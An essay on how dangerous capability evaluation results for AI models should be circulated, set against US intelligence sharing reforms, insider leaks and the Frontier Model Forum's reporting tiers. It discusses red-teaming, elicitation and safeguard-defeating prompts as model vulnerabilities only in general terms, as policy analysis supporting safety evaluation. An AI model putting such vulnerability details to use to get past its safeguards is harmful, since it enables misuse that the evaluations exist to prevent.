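# Need to know versus need to share for dangerous capability evaluation results

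## Evaluation results and the two rules for circulating them

Companies that build the most capable AI models and government institutes run dangerous capability evaluations, which test these models for abilities that could help someone cause large-scale harm, mainly through cyberattacks or biological or chemical weapons. The results help people who could reduce the danger, but parts of them would also help people who want to exploit it, so whoever holds the results has to decide who else may see them. Two rules for handling government secrets can guide this decision. Need to know gives restricted information only to people who hold a clearance and whose specific duties require it. Need to share sends information by default to everyone whose work it might help, because its holder cannot foresee who will need it.

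### How evaluators test for a dangerous capability

The simplest method is a benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks given to a model and usually scored automatically. The Virology Capabilities Test, for example, has 322 questions about practical laboratory know-how, written by virologists with doctoral training. Other teams can easily repeat a benchmark and compare scores. But as Zhang (2026) points out in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, a benchmark captures little of the back-and-forth of real misuse, in which a person asks, fails and asks again.

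Expert red-teaming, in which specialists play the adversary and try to get dangerous help out of the model, comes closer to that. The findings depend heavily on who the specialists are and what resources they have. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) raises the more basic objection that the exercise tends to stop once the model produces harmful text, and that the reports rarely measure what the same person could have managed with an ordinary web search.

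A controlled uplift trial measures that difference. Uplift is how much better people perform a harmful task, or a safe stand-in for it, with the model than without it. Researchers give one group access to the model and a comparable group conventional tools, then compare their performance. In a March 2026 trial that Zhang describes, novices with access to several leading models were about four times as accurate on biosecurity knowledge tasks as novices with internet search alone. Knowledge tasks are still quite different from laboratory work. In *Grant-Making to Address AI-Bio Risk Challenges*, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes a larger study it is funding with the non-profit Sentinel Bio, in which non-experts attempt expert-level biological work by hand.

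Anyone who receives a claim of "uplift" should ask what the word means. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists contradictory uses: the research organisation RAND has used it for any gain in human performance from AI, the British government's AI institute has used it for help to people with harmful aims, and OpenAI has sometimes used it for the improvement of one model version over another. Trials can also go wrong, for example if members of the control group secretly use a chatbot or the developer updates the model halfway through.

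None of these methods can prove a model harmless, because a more determined tester might have elicited greater capabilities. Anthropic acknowledged this limit in February 2026, when it could not confidently rule out, even after extensive testing, that its Claude Opus 4.6 model would help a moderately resourced state weapons programme.

### What one result contains

An evaluation result has several parts, and its holder can release some without the others. Developers usually publish a selection in the model report (often called a system card or model card) that they issue with a new model. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga et al., 2025) proposed a standard for what these reports should include, and its invented examples give a fair idea of what the parts look like.

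- The headline finding is the overall judgement, for instance that a model has crossed its developer's threshold for biological risk.
- The method covers the form of the test, the number of questions, the participants, the scoring and the human score that serves as a comparison. In one specimen the evaluators fix in advance that a score below 60%, the level of a novice with undergraduate science training, is strong evidence that the model lacks expert troubleshooting skill.
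- The threat model sets out who would do the harm, with what means and by what route. The specimen has a small group with no more than an undergraduate science background and about $15,000.
- Elicitation details describe the effort that went into getting the model's best performance, such as tools or extra training, and whether its safeguards were switched on. Without them a reader cannot tell a weak model from a weak attempt.
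- Transcripts record what the testers asked and what the model answered. A good answer to a biological question may be a usable protocol. The specimen blacks out the pathogen, the gene and more than a thousand words of procedure.
- A specific vulnerability is either a way to make a particular model produce hazardous information, or a flaw that the model has found in somebody else's system. The developer can fix the first. Only the owner of the other system can fix the second, and that owner may have no idea that a test took place.

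Some parts of an evaluation's results are so much more hazardous than others that the Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* assigns the parts to separate reporting tiers, each with a set audience.

### Who has to give a reason

*Executive Order 13526* (Obama, 2009) set three conditions for seeing US classified information: an agency has found the person eligible, the person has signed a non-disclosure agreement, and the person needs that specific information to perform or assist a lawful government function. The third condition is the legal definition of need to know. *Intelligence Information* (Congressional Research Service, 2011) contrasted this work-related requirement with "generalized curiosity". The order also required agencies to make information as accessible as possible to people who met the conditions, and allowed disclosure to others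 when there was an imminent threat to life.

The word "specific" creates the difficulty, because somebody has to know beforehand which person needs which fact. A US commission on weapons intelligence argued in 2005 that information providers on a shared network cannot know this, and that users should therefore see whatever their clearance permits. US intelligence agencies moved toward this approach after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

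Both rules keep some form of vetting, but they differ over who has to give a reason. Need to know requires one from the person who wants the information, while need to share requires one from the holder who wants to withhold it. The Congressional Research Service thought this could be seen as a false choice, since information must always reach everyone with a genuine need, however many they are. That is true, but it does not help much when the need becomes obvious only afterwards.

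Obama's order covered information that the US government owned, produced or controlled. A company that tests its own model ordinarily works outside that system and cannot grant clearances, so it has to build a substitute from contracts and its own vetting. One substitute is a trusted network, a named group of developers, agencies, researchers or vendors who receive non-public findings under agreed terms.

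### How true information does harm

*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as the risk that spreading true information will cause harm or enable someone to cause it. For example, a family's accurate timetable can help a burglar by showing when the family will be out, even though it contains no advice on burglary.

An attention hazard is a narrower risk, in which drawing attention to facts causes harm even when the facts are already public. Someone who wants to do damage has many possible methods to choose from, most of them poor, and a report that dwells on one shortens the search. Trying to suppress information can also draw attention to it. Bostrom's example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book by Peter Wright that became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it.

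Even the headline finding of an evaluation may not be safe to share because, as Bostrom noted, merely demonstrating that something is possible can encourage others to attempt it. Conspicuously refusing to publish also reveals information. If a developer that has always reported biology scores suddenly stops, attentive readers will know to look at biology.

### Who wants a result, and what for

| Recipient | What it would do with the result | What it mostly needs |
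|---|---|---|
| Other AI developers | Check their own models for the same ability or weakness, and improve their tests | Method, elicitation details, type of vulnerability |
| Governments | Warn those at risk, prepare a response, judge a developer's safeguards | Headline finding and threat model, sometimes everything |
| Defenders, such as software maintainers and public health bodies | Fix the flaw or put protection in place | The specific vulnerability, or a clear instruction to act |
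| Researchers | Repeat the test, find its mistakes, design a better one | Method, elicitation details, sample questions |
| The public, including customers and investors | Decide how far to trust the model and its maker | Headline finding, with enough method to judge it |

Governments both produce and receive evaluation results. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tests models before and after release. The US Commerce Department has a testing centre, CAISI, which was renamed CAISSI in autumn 2026. A government may also run a classified benchmark, a test whose contents and results are state secrets, in which case the developer has to ask for the findings.

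Defenders can sometimes act on very little information. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that unreleased models had helped their researchers find weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government first. They withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery but published advice to move quickly to the newer "post-quantum" standards, which rest on different mathematics. A network operator can follow that advice without knowing which algorithm is weak.

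Saying so little fed public alarm. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, described a week of increasingly dire speculation, including fears that banks and large parts of the internet were days or weeks from exposure. Disclosure had been easier in July 2026, when Anthropic openly described two new attacks in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) and noted that neither affected any system in use.

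### The cost of error in each direction

Sharing an evaluation result too widely can give an attacker a working method, and the sharing can't be undone. The intelligence agencies' best-known example of oversharing is the WikiLeaks release of US diplomatic cables, which began in 2010. According to the Congressional Research Service, one soldier in Iraq had reportedly downloaded many thousands of the cables, at a time when the military's secret-level network had between 400,000 and 500,000 users.

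When a result is shared too narrowly, someone who needs it cannot act on it. In December 2009, passengers and crew stopped a man's attempt to blow up an airliner as it approached Detroit. His father had already warned US embassy officers in Nigeria, but relevant reports did not reach all the analysts who needed them.

A leak is easier to notice than a warning that reached nobody, which usually comes to light only if harm follows and someone investigates. A leak can also be dated and often traced to someone, so people who handle sensitive results probably worry more about leaks, whichever risk is greater.

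Warnings about AI models also become less useful with time. Zhang cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, trail the best closed ones by six months to a year. In August 2025 OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below the company's leading closed model on a test of practical biological knowledge. If those figures are any guide, defenders who are told promptly about a dangerous ability in a closed model have perhaps a year before anyone can download a model with a similar ability, and any delay in telling them shortens that time.

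### A result is not the model

Knowing a model's evaluation results is separate from being able to use the model, and a developer can grant either without the other. In September 2026, Axios reported in *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026), OpenAI announced that its Astra model had reached a "critical" cybersecurity threshold and said that only trusted testers would at first get its most powerful cybersecurity capabilities. Developers also commonly do the opposite, putting a model on general sale with a report that leaves out how they tested it.

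Outside evaluators need a mix of both rules. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) separates access to the model, information about it and the time allowed for the work. At the lowest level, an evaluator can only send the model questions and read the answers, and has minimal background information. At the highest, the evaluator can examine the model's internal workings and has comprehensive information. An embedded assessor, an outsider who works within the developer with access close to that of staff, may see a great deal but have no right to pass it on.

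The distinction also affects how much secrecy can achieve. Anyone with unrestricted use of a model can rerun the test and produce new transcripts, so withholding the old ones does little more than make an attacker spend some time and effort. While the model is kept secure, the result may be the only dangerous part that can leak, so restricting it does more good.

### Checking a claim of hazard

Developers have other reasons to keep results to themselves. A bad finding may frighten customers or invite regulation, and a detailed method may help a competitor. Axios noted that OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public while assuring governments that their models were not unacceptably risky. These motives are hard to separate from concerns about misuse, even when a developer acts in good faith. The Frontier Model Forum cites misuse risks and proprietary concerns in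 the same sentence when it explains why specifics of training data should stay private.

McCaslin and colleagues cite two cases from other industries. Volkswagen manipulated its emissions tests, and the drug company Merck obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years before the drug left the market. An AI developer could mislead more subtly by reporting only the scores it obtained with safeguards switched on, making the model look less dangerous than it would after someone bypassed them.

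US classification rules include some safeguards against this problem. Obama forbade officials to classify information to prevent embarrassment or restrain competition, and required agencies to let authorised holders challenge a classification before an impartial reviewer without retribution. Those provisions bind the government but don't apply when a company decides for itself to withhold information as hazardous.

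A developer that says its model lacks a dangerous ability has less reason to withhold details, and some of the experts the Frontier Model Forum consulted want more openness in that case. For hazardous details, McCaslin and colleagues recommend that the developer leave them out of the public report, show them to an independent body such as a government AI institute, and publish that body's statement about them. The statement is useful only if the body saw the withheld material itself, so readers should look for confirmation that it did.

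## What happened when US intelligence agencies shared more widely

### Clues in separate files

Before the attacks of September 2001, several US agencies held clues about the plotters but kept them in separate files, partly for legal reasons. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 let the government wiretap people inside the United States under special court orders, as long as the purpose was to gather foreign intelligence. *Sharing Law Enforcement and Intelligence Information* (Congressional Research Service, 2007) describes how Justice Department officials came to fear that judges would throw out evidence, or even strike down the act, if prosecutors seemed to be using these orders to build criminal cases. Officials therefore kept intelligence files away from prosecutors, a separation that people called "the wall".

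Habit also affected what the FBI shared. In June 2000 a national commission on terrorism reported that the FBI promptly passed on warnings of specific threats but was much less likely to pass on information that involved no immediate threat, even though it could be very valuable in the long run.

The 9/11 Commission, the official inquiry that reported in 2004, found that agencies had failed to share information in several ways. In January 2000 the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications, had material that would have helped identify Nawaf al Hazmi, later one of the hijackers. Other agencies could have obtained it by asking, but none did. In other cases, an agency sent information only through a restricted channel, or someone asked for information that the agency was not allowed to share.

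The Commission blamed need to know for all of this. Officials who release information only to people with a demonstrated need are assuming that someone can tell in advance who will use it, and that accidental disclosure is a bigger risk than failing to share. The Commission thought the second assumption had made sense in the Cold War but no longer did. Officials also had an incentive to withhold information, because they risked criminal, civil or disciplinary penalties for sharing too much, while nobody was punished for sharing too little.

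Its remedy was to write each report in layers. The author would separate the information from the sources and methods behind it, and put the most shareable version first, so that as many people as possible could read at least that much. A reader who needed more could ask for it and would get it if the network's rules allowed, and the system would record who had seen what. The first layer matters most, because people cannot ask for details of something they have never heard of.

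It is uncertain how much difference better sharing would have made in 2001. The Congressional Research Service cautioned that the best analysts might have missed the plot even with access to every agency's files.

### From need to know to a "responsibility to provide"

Congress removed most of the wall within weeks of the attacks, through the USA PATRIOT Act. The Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004 created a Director of National Intelligence with authority to make intelligence as widely available inside the agencies as national security allowed, and a National Counterterrorism Center with access to everything relevant to terrorist plots. In October 2005 President George W. Bush's Executive Order 13388 required agencies to share terrorism information and created a council of the main departments to oversee the sharing.

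The 2004 act also required the president to establish an Information Sharing Environment, which was a set of common procedures and technical standards rather than a database. According to the Congressional Research Service in 2011, a very small office wrote them for defence, intelligence, homeland security, foreign affairs and law enforcement, so that each agency could trust the others' security. The office had no control over what any agency shared.

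The fullest argument for the new approach came from the WMD Commission (2005), a presidential commission on why the agencies had misjudged Iraq's weapons. Its chapter *Information Sharing* started from the existing rule, which required each person who held a secret to check that the next person needed it. That can work when one official hands a document to another, but on a network the author never meets the readers. The Commission took as its model Intelink, the agencies' classified version of the web, where users could already open anything broadly available at their level of clearance.

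The Commission said the network would need strong proof of each user's identity and careful audits, including questions about why somebody had opened a particular report. Exceptionally sensitive material would stay within small groups, sometimes a list of named individuals. The Commission recognized that such groups would recreate the old problem, since an outsider who needed their information would not know whom to ask. It suggested a catalogue with a short summary of each holding and a contact who could quickly decide on access. It admitted that some summaries would themselves be too sensitive to list.

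The WMD Commission also wanted to take decisions about sharing away from the agencies that collected the information. These agencies tended to undervalue sharing, and the Commission believed they held information in trust for the nation and did not own it. It thought anyone who wanted to keep a report off the network should have to prove that this served the national interest. It recommended making one office responsible for both sharing and security, because the security side had until then "held all the trump cards".

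In January 2009, the Director of National Intelligence made much of this a rule. Intelligence Community Directive 501, which the Congressional Research Service quotes, required agencies to act as stewards of their information with a predominant "responsibility to provide". They had to let authorised staff find everything they collected or wrote through automated search, unless the Director decided otherwise. Those staff had a "responsibility to discover" information that might help their work.

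### What the reforms achieved

The success of wider sharing that officials cite most often is the 2009 arrest of Najibullah Zazi before he could bomb the New York subway. They also credited cooperation between agencies for the raid that killed Osama bin Laden in May 2011. Both claims are plausible, though they come largely from people with a stake in the reforms. Byman (2025), in *Improving U.S. Intelligence Sharing with Allies and Partners*, notes that Zazi's capture relied heavily on British intelligence. The long-standing relationship between the American and British services may therefore deserve as much credit as the new arrangements in Washington.

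Two failures came within weeks of each other in late 2009. On 5 November, an Army major, Nidal Hasan, killed 13 people at Fort Hood in Texas. The FBI had messages from Hasan to a man under investigation for terrorism, but it could not easily connect the first messages with later ones. Officers on loan from other agencies to the FBI's terrorism task forces often lacked proper access to FBI databases, even when they were leading the investigations.

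Then came the attempt to bomb a Detroit flight on Christmas Day. A Senate committee found that nobody had meant to restrict the relevant reports, but some went out only after the attempt, and some FBI analysts could not open all of them. Analysts at the National Counterterrorism Center, which Congress had created to put such clues together, did not connect the reports they had. Two senators on the committee blamed the technology, because analysts had to search many separate databases on top of their daily work and relied on memory to link what they found.

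Wider access lets analysts open reports they couldn't see before, but it doesn't help those who already have too many. Sims and Gallucci (2010), a Georgetown professor and the head of the MacArthur Foundation, made this objection in the *Washington Post* a few weeks after the Detroit attempt. They argued that sharing information takes time, that details get lost or garbled on the way, and that if every agency has to share with every other, the critical item becomes harder to spot among similar ones.

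They wanted intelligence to go first to whoever could act on it. An embassy with a reliable source should be able to flag a name directly to the airlines, without waiting for analysts in Washington to gather the rest of the information. A ticket agent who knew that a father was worried about his son could have reacted when the son paid cash and checked no bags. This approach seems right for a warning with an obvious recipient. It would have helped less with the information about al Hazmi, which nobody knew to ask for.

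### How the diplomatic cables got out

The WikiLeaks case began with an effort to help soldiers. The Defense Department had already built SIPRNet, a classified network for material up to the "secret" level, in the mid-1990s. According to trial testimony reported by Courthouse News, the department led a programme, started in 2003, to share State Department information more widely, and in 2006 it became a database called Net-Centric Diplomacy. SIPRNet reached about two thousand military locations, and any of its several hundred thousand users could search material from any connected agency that allowed it.

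One of those users was Chelsea Manning, an Army private in Baghdad. Manning took some 260,000 State Department cables, as well as military material, according to *Statement of Ranking Member Susan M. Collins* (Collins, 2011). WikiLeaks began publishing the cables in November 2010, after releasing military records from Afghanistan and Iraq.

Defense officials Takai and Ferguson (2011), in *Joint Statement for the Record*, acknowledged to a Senate committee that a large amount of data had been open to users with few or no access controls. Units in the field relied too much on removable discs and drives, and the department had little ability to detect unusual behaviour on its classified networks. Route Fifty's *DOD need for info-sharing speed backfired with WikiLeaks* (2011) quoted Ferguson as admitting that "we took a risk" so that forces could reach into any database.

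The department could have shared as openly with much less risk. In 2005 the WMD Commission recommended strong identification and auditing, and suggested terminals that could not write to a CD. It noted that all of this technology was already on sale. Press accounts that the Congressional Research Service cites claimed that government systems already had some of the relevant features but that nobody had switched them on.

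### Access limits, barriers to copying and audit

In March 2011 Corin Stone, the official responsible for information sharing among the intelligence agencies, described three kinds of control:

- Access controls let people find and open what their duties require, and nothing else.
- Technical protection limits what people can copy or move, especially in bulk, for example by disabling thumb drives and CDs.
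- Audit and monitoring record how people use the system, flag unusual activity and follow it up.

The Defense Department first restricted copying, which was the quickest problem to fix. By that March it had disabled writing to removable media on all but about 12% of SIPRNet machines. The rest could still write to removable media for operational reasons, but under strict controls, such as designated terminals that took two people to operate. The department also planned to issue 500,000 smart cards by the end of 2012 to link users to the data they opened.

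Controlling access was harder. Takai and Ferguson warned that it would be difficult to define everyone's role and decide what each role should see. A financial analyst would not need most intelligence data, but a general intelligence analyst or a military planner would still need "enormous amounts" of it. Access controls work well only when somebody can describe the job in advance, and doing so had been the original difficulty in counterterrorism.

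Monitoring came next, and by February 2012 Defense officials said they were watching SIPRNet for certain anomalies. In answers that the Federation of American Scientists published in *Network monitoring* (2012), they added that simply knowing about the monitoring would deter misuse.

The State Department responded by reducing the number of people who could read its cables. It disconnected its cable database from SIPRNet, as Time reported in *State Pulls the Plug On SIPRNet*. Patrick Kennedy, the under secretary for management, recommended the move, and the White House approved it. The cables remained available on JWICS, a top-secret network with a more limited distribution. The department also kept sending them automatically to more than 65 agencies, each of which had specified the kinds of reporting it needed.

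Kennedy (2011), in *Statement of Ambassador Patrick Kennedy*, proposed letting people outside that distribution search the cables by keyword. They would see only details such as the subject line, and would request the text through their own agency. This is close to the library catalogue of 2005. Kennedy also thought that after 2001 officials had asked technical experts to solve a policy question, and that agencies should decide what to share before working out how.

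Few in Congress wanted to go back to the old need-to-know rule. Mike Rogers, who chaired the House Intelligence Committee, said that need to share had "got us into trouble", but he called for smarter controls that would not deny responsible staff the information they needed. Collins warned against a hasty retreat from sharing. The Markle Foundation, whose task force had influenced the original reforms, argued in *The Sweet Spot* that agencies could both share information and protect it if access depended on a person's mission and permissions, and if nobody could alter the audit record.

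The Congressional Research Service, which had called the choice between the two rules arguably a false one, also hoped that better technology would make users more accountable. But it doubted that controls alone could ever be enough. A clerk with the right access can leak as easily as a senior official. Some of the most sensitive secrets, such as an agent's name or the fact that a code has been broken, are short enough to memorise.

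### Snowden

Edward Snowden worked for a contractor as a systems administrator at an NSA site in Hawaii. He began mass downloads in July 2012, five months after Defense officials described the deterrent effect of monitoring on a different network. The most detailed official account is the House Intelligence Committee's *Review of the Unauthorized Disclosures* (2016). The Committee was openly hostile to Snowden, did not interview him or his co-workers, and released the document with heavy redactions. The document is more useful for its description of how he copied the files than for its judgements of his character.

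By that account, Snowden needed no advanced skills. He used two ordinary programs, wget and DownThemAll, to download large numbers of files automatically from lists of web addresses. Administrators had these programs for legitimate purposes. He then used his administrator's privileges to search colleagues' personal network drives, and got several colleagues to give him their login details. Another administrator noticed that Snowden's personal drive was unusually full and asked why. Snowden gave a work-related explanation, which must have sounded reasonable, since part of his job was to move large numbers of files between servers.

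The intelligence agencies estimated that Edward Snowden removed nearly 1.5 million documents from the NSA's internal network and JWICS. By August 2016, the press had published or referred to less than 0.1 per cent of them.

The House Intelligence Committee thought that fairly simple measures would have prevented the loss or greatly reduced it: automatic detection of bulk downloading tools, disabling removable media for staff who didn't need them for work, and requiring two people for any transfer. Officials had described such measures to Congress in March 2011. A bill that both houses passed that year gave the intelligence agencies until October 2013 to introduce automated detection of insider threats, but Snowden's disclosures began in June 2013.

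So the case mostly shows what happens when controls are written down but not carried out. Afterwards, the NSA drew up a list of security improvements, but many were unfinished a year later and four were still outstanding in August 2016. That month the Defense Department's inspector general found that the NSA had not effectively reduced the number of users with special privileges.

### Teixeira

Jack Teixeira, a 21-year-old member of the Massachusetts Air National Guard, was arrested in April 2023 for posting classified information on Discord, a chat platform, and pleaded guilty the following year. He maintained computer systems at an intelligence unit, and had a top-secret clearance and access to JWICS for that work. This access also let him read the intelligence on JWICS.

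The Air Force Inspector General's *Unauthorized Disclosure of National Security Information* (2023), written before the criminal case ended, describes how little technology the leak required. Teixeira reportedly began by typing out text, perhaps as early as February 2022. Around January 2023, worried about being caught copying at work, he started taking documents home to photograph. He was often alone for hours on night shifts, and nobody monitored printing, which a ban on thumb drives does not prevent.

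Teixeira's colleagues saw him reading intelligence in the summer of 2022 and writing on a sticky note in September. A supervisor told him to shred the note, but nobody checked what was on it or whether he had shredded it. In October he asked suspiciously detailed questions at a briefing, and in January 2023 a colleague saw him reading intelligence again. Supervisors wrote memos and twice ordered him to stop. They did not report the earlier incidents to the proper security officials, partly because they feared those officials would "overreact", and they reported only a much softened version of the last one. The Air Force Inspector General concluded that a proper report could have ended the leak several months earlier. The Air Force disciplined 15 people, some of whom lost command positions, according to WBUR's *Air Force disciplines 15 in connection to Teixeira case* (2023).

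The unit had also encouraged its technicians to attend weekly intelligence briefings so they would understand why their work mattered. The Inspector General considered this improper because the briefings gave the technicians more information than they needed and made it harder to question anyone's curiosity. Some staff believed that a clearance and a login entitled them to read anything they could find on JWICS.

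That mistake is easy to understand. A 1995 executive order had defined need to know as a decision made by the person holding the information before sharing it, but on a network people can retrieve information without anyone handing it to them. The Air Force Inspector General therefore favoured the version of the rule that already applied to the most sensitive intelligence, under which people may acquire only what is essential to their duties. That version also makes readers responsible, but it works only if someone checks that they follow it.

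Snowden and Teixeira both had access to the material they took because they maintained the systems, not because they were its intended readers. Moving secrets to a smaller network, as the State Department did with its cables, reduces the number of readers, but administrators still have access. Someone who restricts an AI evaluation result to six named people should also check who administers the server that stores it.

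In both cases, warnings about the leaker did not reach people who could have acted on them. An official review found that the investigators who did Snowden's 2011 background check never contacted his former supervisors at the CIA, who had concerns about him. Investigators found some negative information about Teixeira before he got his clearance, but they did not routinely pass such details to a person's unit. Better sharing of information about the people with access might have protected the secrets.

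### How far the comparison with AI evaluations holds

The case for opening up the intelligence networks was that nobody could foresee who would need a given piece of information. A flight manifest or a visa application may mean nothing until someone compares it with a report from another agency. An evaluation result is already a finding, because somebody chose a question and ran a test to answer it. Most of its potential users are known at least by type, such as other developers, a few government offices and the owners of vulnerable software. The holder can usually say what each of them needs, so need to know is much more workable here than it was in counterterrorism.

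There are exceptions. A model may find a flaw in software whose maintainers the testers have never heard of, or an outside researcher may spot a mistake in the test. Several developers may each see a small rise in the same ability and think little of it, which resembles the problem of the separate files before 2001. A catalogue like those proposed in 2005 and 2011 seems a good solution. An entry could give the general subject, the date and a contact without any technical details, although for some findings even naming the subject would draw unwanted attention.

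Another difference is that intelligence agencies mainly protect the informant or intercept behind a report, so the 9/11 Commission could propose removing those details and sharing the rest. In a biological evaluation, the remaining content may itself be dangerous, since a working protocol is hazardous whatever its source. Layered reports are still useful, but the author has to divide them differently, with the conclusion and any advice in the top layer and the technical details underneath.

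Barriers to bulk copying would have helped a great deal against Manning and Snowden, who took huge quantities of files. But the most hazardous part of an evaluation result may fit on a single page. When it does, limits on who can read it matter more than limits on how much anyone can copy.

Byman points out that jihadist groups had little ability to penetrate Western intelligence services, so wide sharing after 2001 carried a risk of leaks but little risk of spies. Adversaries now include China and Russia, whose capable services actively try to penetrate those of the United States and its allies. If an AI developer has to worry about Chinese and Russian services too, the sharing practices of the 2000s are too relaxed a model for its most hazardous results.

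Finally, a private company usually holds the evaluation result, unless a government runs the test, as with a classified benchmark. The US government could impose a responsibility to provide on its intelligence agencies because it already owned the information and one official had authority over all of them. AI developers own their results and compete with one another, and no official has comparable authority over the whole industry. The incentives against sharing that the 9/11 Commission criticised are probably stronger in a company, where disclosing a bad result can reduce sales and there is often no penalty for withholding it.

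The WMD Commission did not trust agencies to judge their own reasons for withholding information, so its solution was to give the decision to withhold to someone above the agency. There is no obvious reason to trust companies more. For a developer, the nearest equivalent is an outside body that can see the full result and ask why others have not received it. That body would need a law or a contract to give it that right.

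## Sorting a result into parts and judging the risk of each

The Frontier Model Forum published its reporting tiers on 18 March 2025, after discussions with experts and its member companies. The tiers divide a biological evaluation into 18 parts and assign each part to one of three audiences: the public, a trusted network, or the few parties who must act on it. By default a part stays with the smaller audience, and the holder should widen that audience only with high confidence that doing so will create no information or attention hazard. The WMD Commission had wanted the opposite default for intelligence, where anyone who withheld a report would bear the burden of proof. The Forum's default makes sense where the content itself is dangerous.

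### What goes in each tier

| Audience | Part of the result | Reason for the placement | Moves with the result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Research question | Tells other researchers what the study covered | No |
| Public | Scientific domain | Gives context, if it stays as general as "virology" | Sub-domain only |
| Public | High-level methods | Outside experts can judge the findings | No |
| Public | Methods for public benchmarks | Public tests benefit from public discussion | No |
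| Public | Participants' backgrounds | Helps readers spot bias and limits | Level of detail only |
| Public | Models tested | Others can repeat or extend the study | Yes |
| Public | Task examples | Make the results concrete and help others write tests | Yes |
| Public | Analysis method | Scientists can check the calculations | Yes |
| Public | Main findings | Give safety claims credibility | Yes |
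| Public | Public benchmark results | Readers can compare models | No |
| Public | Limitations | Discourage misreading | No |
| Trusted network | Full threat model | Experts need to discuss it, but it describes how to do harm | Yes |
| Trusted network | In-depth methods | May include hazardous or proprietary material | No |
| Trusted network | Detailed interpretation | Experts can improve the test, but specifics may be hazardous | Yes |
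| Trusted network | Elicitation techniques | Others need them to reproduce a score, but so might an attacker | Yes |
| Those who must act | Specific model vulnerabilities | Tell an attacker how to exploit a particular model | Yes |
| Those who must act | Training data that improves biological performance | Misuse risk, attention hazard and commercial secrecy | No |
| Those who must act | Private test datasets | Only a few parties need them for a decision | No |

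The Frontier Model Forum says a public report on a benchmark should include one sample question, with details such as the name of the virus removed. The report should also state the model's accuracy and the general level of risk, both before and after the developer adds safeguards. If people took part in the study, the report should include their scores, which the Forum thinks would probably add no risk.

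The trusted network could be the information exchange between the Frontier Model Forum's member companies. The Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* says this exchange will carry material too sensitive to publish. Even inside such a network, the holder should keep the threat model mostly private if the potential harm is very great. The law may also exclude some members. The Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that US export controls can apply to evaluation prompts and the technical content behind them, which limits who may handle them in other countries.

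The third tier follows need to know. Details of a specific vulnerability go only to parties that have a decision to make about it, whether that is the model's developer, the company that deploys the model, the evaluator or a national security body. The holder can tell more people after a fix, or after a set period such as 12 months. A general warning that attackers could exploit some model may go to the trusted network straight away if it doesn't name the model or the method.

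### Parts that move with the result

The Frontier Model Forum marks eight of the 18 parts as dependent on the result, and its footnotes add the biological sub-domain and the amount of detail about participants. For example, a developer would normally name the models it tested, but the Forum advises leaving out a model's name if that model turns out to have a weakness that could significantly increase biological risk. If a model crosses a capability threshold, researchers may publish little more than the overall level of risk.

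The advice conflicts when a publicly available model has a serious weakness. It recommends naming any model that is already public, because outside security experts can then help reduce the danger, but it also recommends not naming a model with a serious weakness. The developer could follow both instructions by fixing the weakness before naming the model, unless the model is open-weight, because the developer cannot fix copies that people have already downloaded.

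Some experts the Forum consulted want every part of a result shared more openly when a developer claims that its model lacks a dangerous ability. They argue that there should be less to leak, because the evaluators looked for the ability and didn't find it, and that outsiders need the detail to check the claim. The second reason is stronger, because the first assumes that the claim is true.

Even then, the developer should not publish everything. If the test questions get into the training data of later models, those models may score well without having the ability. The Forum's brief on multilingual evaluations recommends protected test sets and regular replacement of questions for this reason.

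If the tier depends on the result, it can also reveal the result, because readers will soon learn what an unusually short report means. The developer can reduce this problem by deciding before the trial how much of the method it will publish, whatever the result. It can also publish an overall risk level every time, which tells readers most of what they would otherwise infer.

### The dispute over elicitation details

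The experts disagreed about how widely to share elicitation techniques, which the Frontier Model Forum calls "model enhancements". Many wanted them in the public tier, but the Forum found too little consensus for that and assigned them to the trusted network. It suggests in a footnote that developers could still publish general information, such as the hours of work involved or whether the model had tools.

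The main argument for publishing elicitation techniques is that a score means little unless the reader knows how hard the testers tried. McCaslin and colleagues take this side in their reporting standard, which asks developers to describe their techniques publicly and show any sensitive details to a third party who can vouch for them. The argument against publishing is that the same details could help someone misuse the model or draw attention to its dangerous abilities. Good elicitation can greatly improve a model's performance, and a larger improvement makes the details both more important to readers and potentially more useful to attackers.

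Part of the disagreement probably comes from how much the word covers. Giving a model web search, or letting it answer five times and keeping the best attempt, is common practice, so hiding it would protect nobody. Publishing how to train a model on a specially collected set of virology problems comes closer to giving outsiders instructions for making a more dangerous model, at least if they can train the model themselves. A prompt that defeats the safeguards is a vulnerability and belongs in the third tier. Sorting techniques this way would let a developer publish many of them, but some cases would still be difficult, such as a custom set of tools for planning experiments.

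The Frontier Model Forum said regular review would help keep the tiers effective, but its *Publications* page showed no revision as of September 2026. In its July 2026 brief on multilingual evaluations, the Forum still linked to the original version, listed standard disclosure norms as future work, and called it "increasingly standard" to keep evaluations of advanced cyber, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks private. So developers are still relying on preliminary advice from a time when models were much weaker, even though the Forum had said the advice might change as models improved.

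### An illustrative rule for adding recipients

The tiers describe what kind of audience each part should have, but not how large that audience should be. A simple calculation can help set the size, though it is only an illustration based on assumed figures.

Suppose each recipient leaks with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that all n recipients keep the secret is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one leak is:

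1 − (1 − p)^n

With p = 0.5%, that is about 5% for 10 recipients and 63% for 200.

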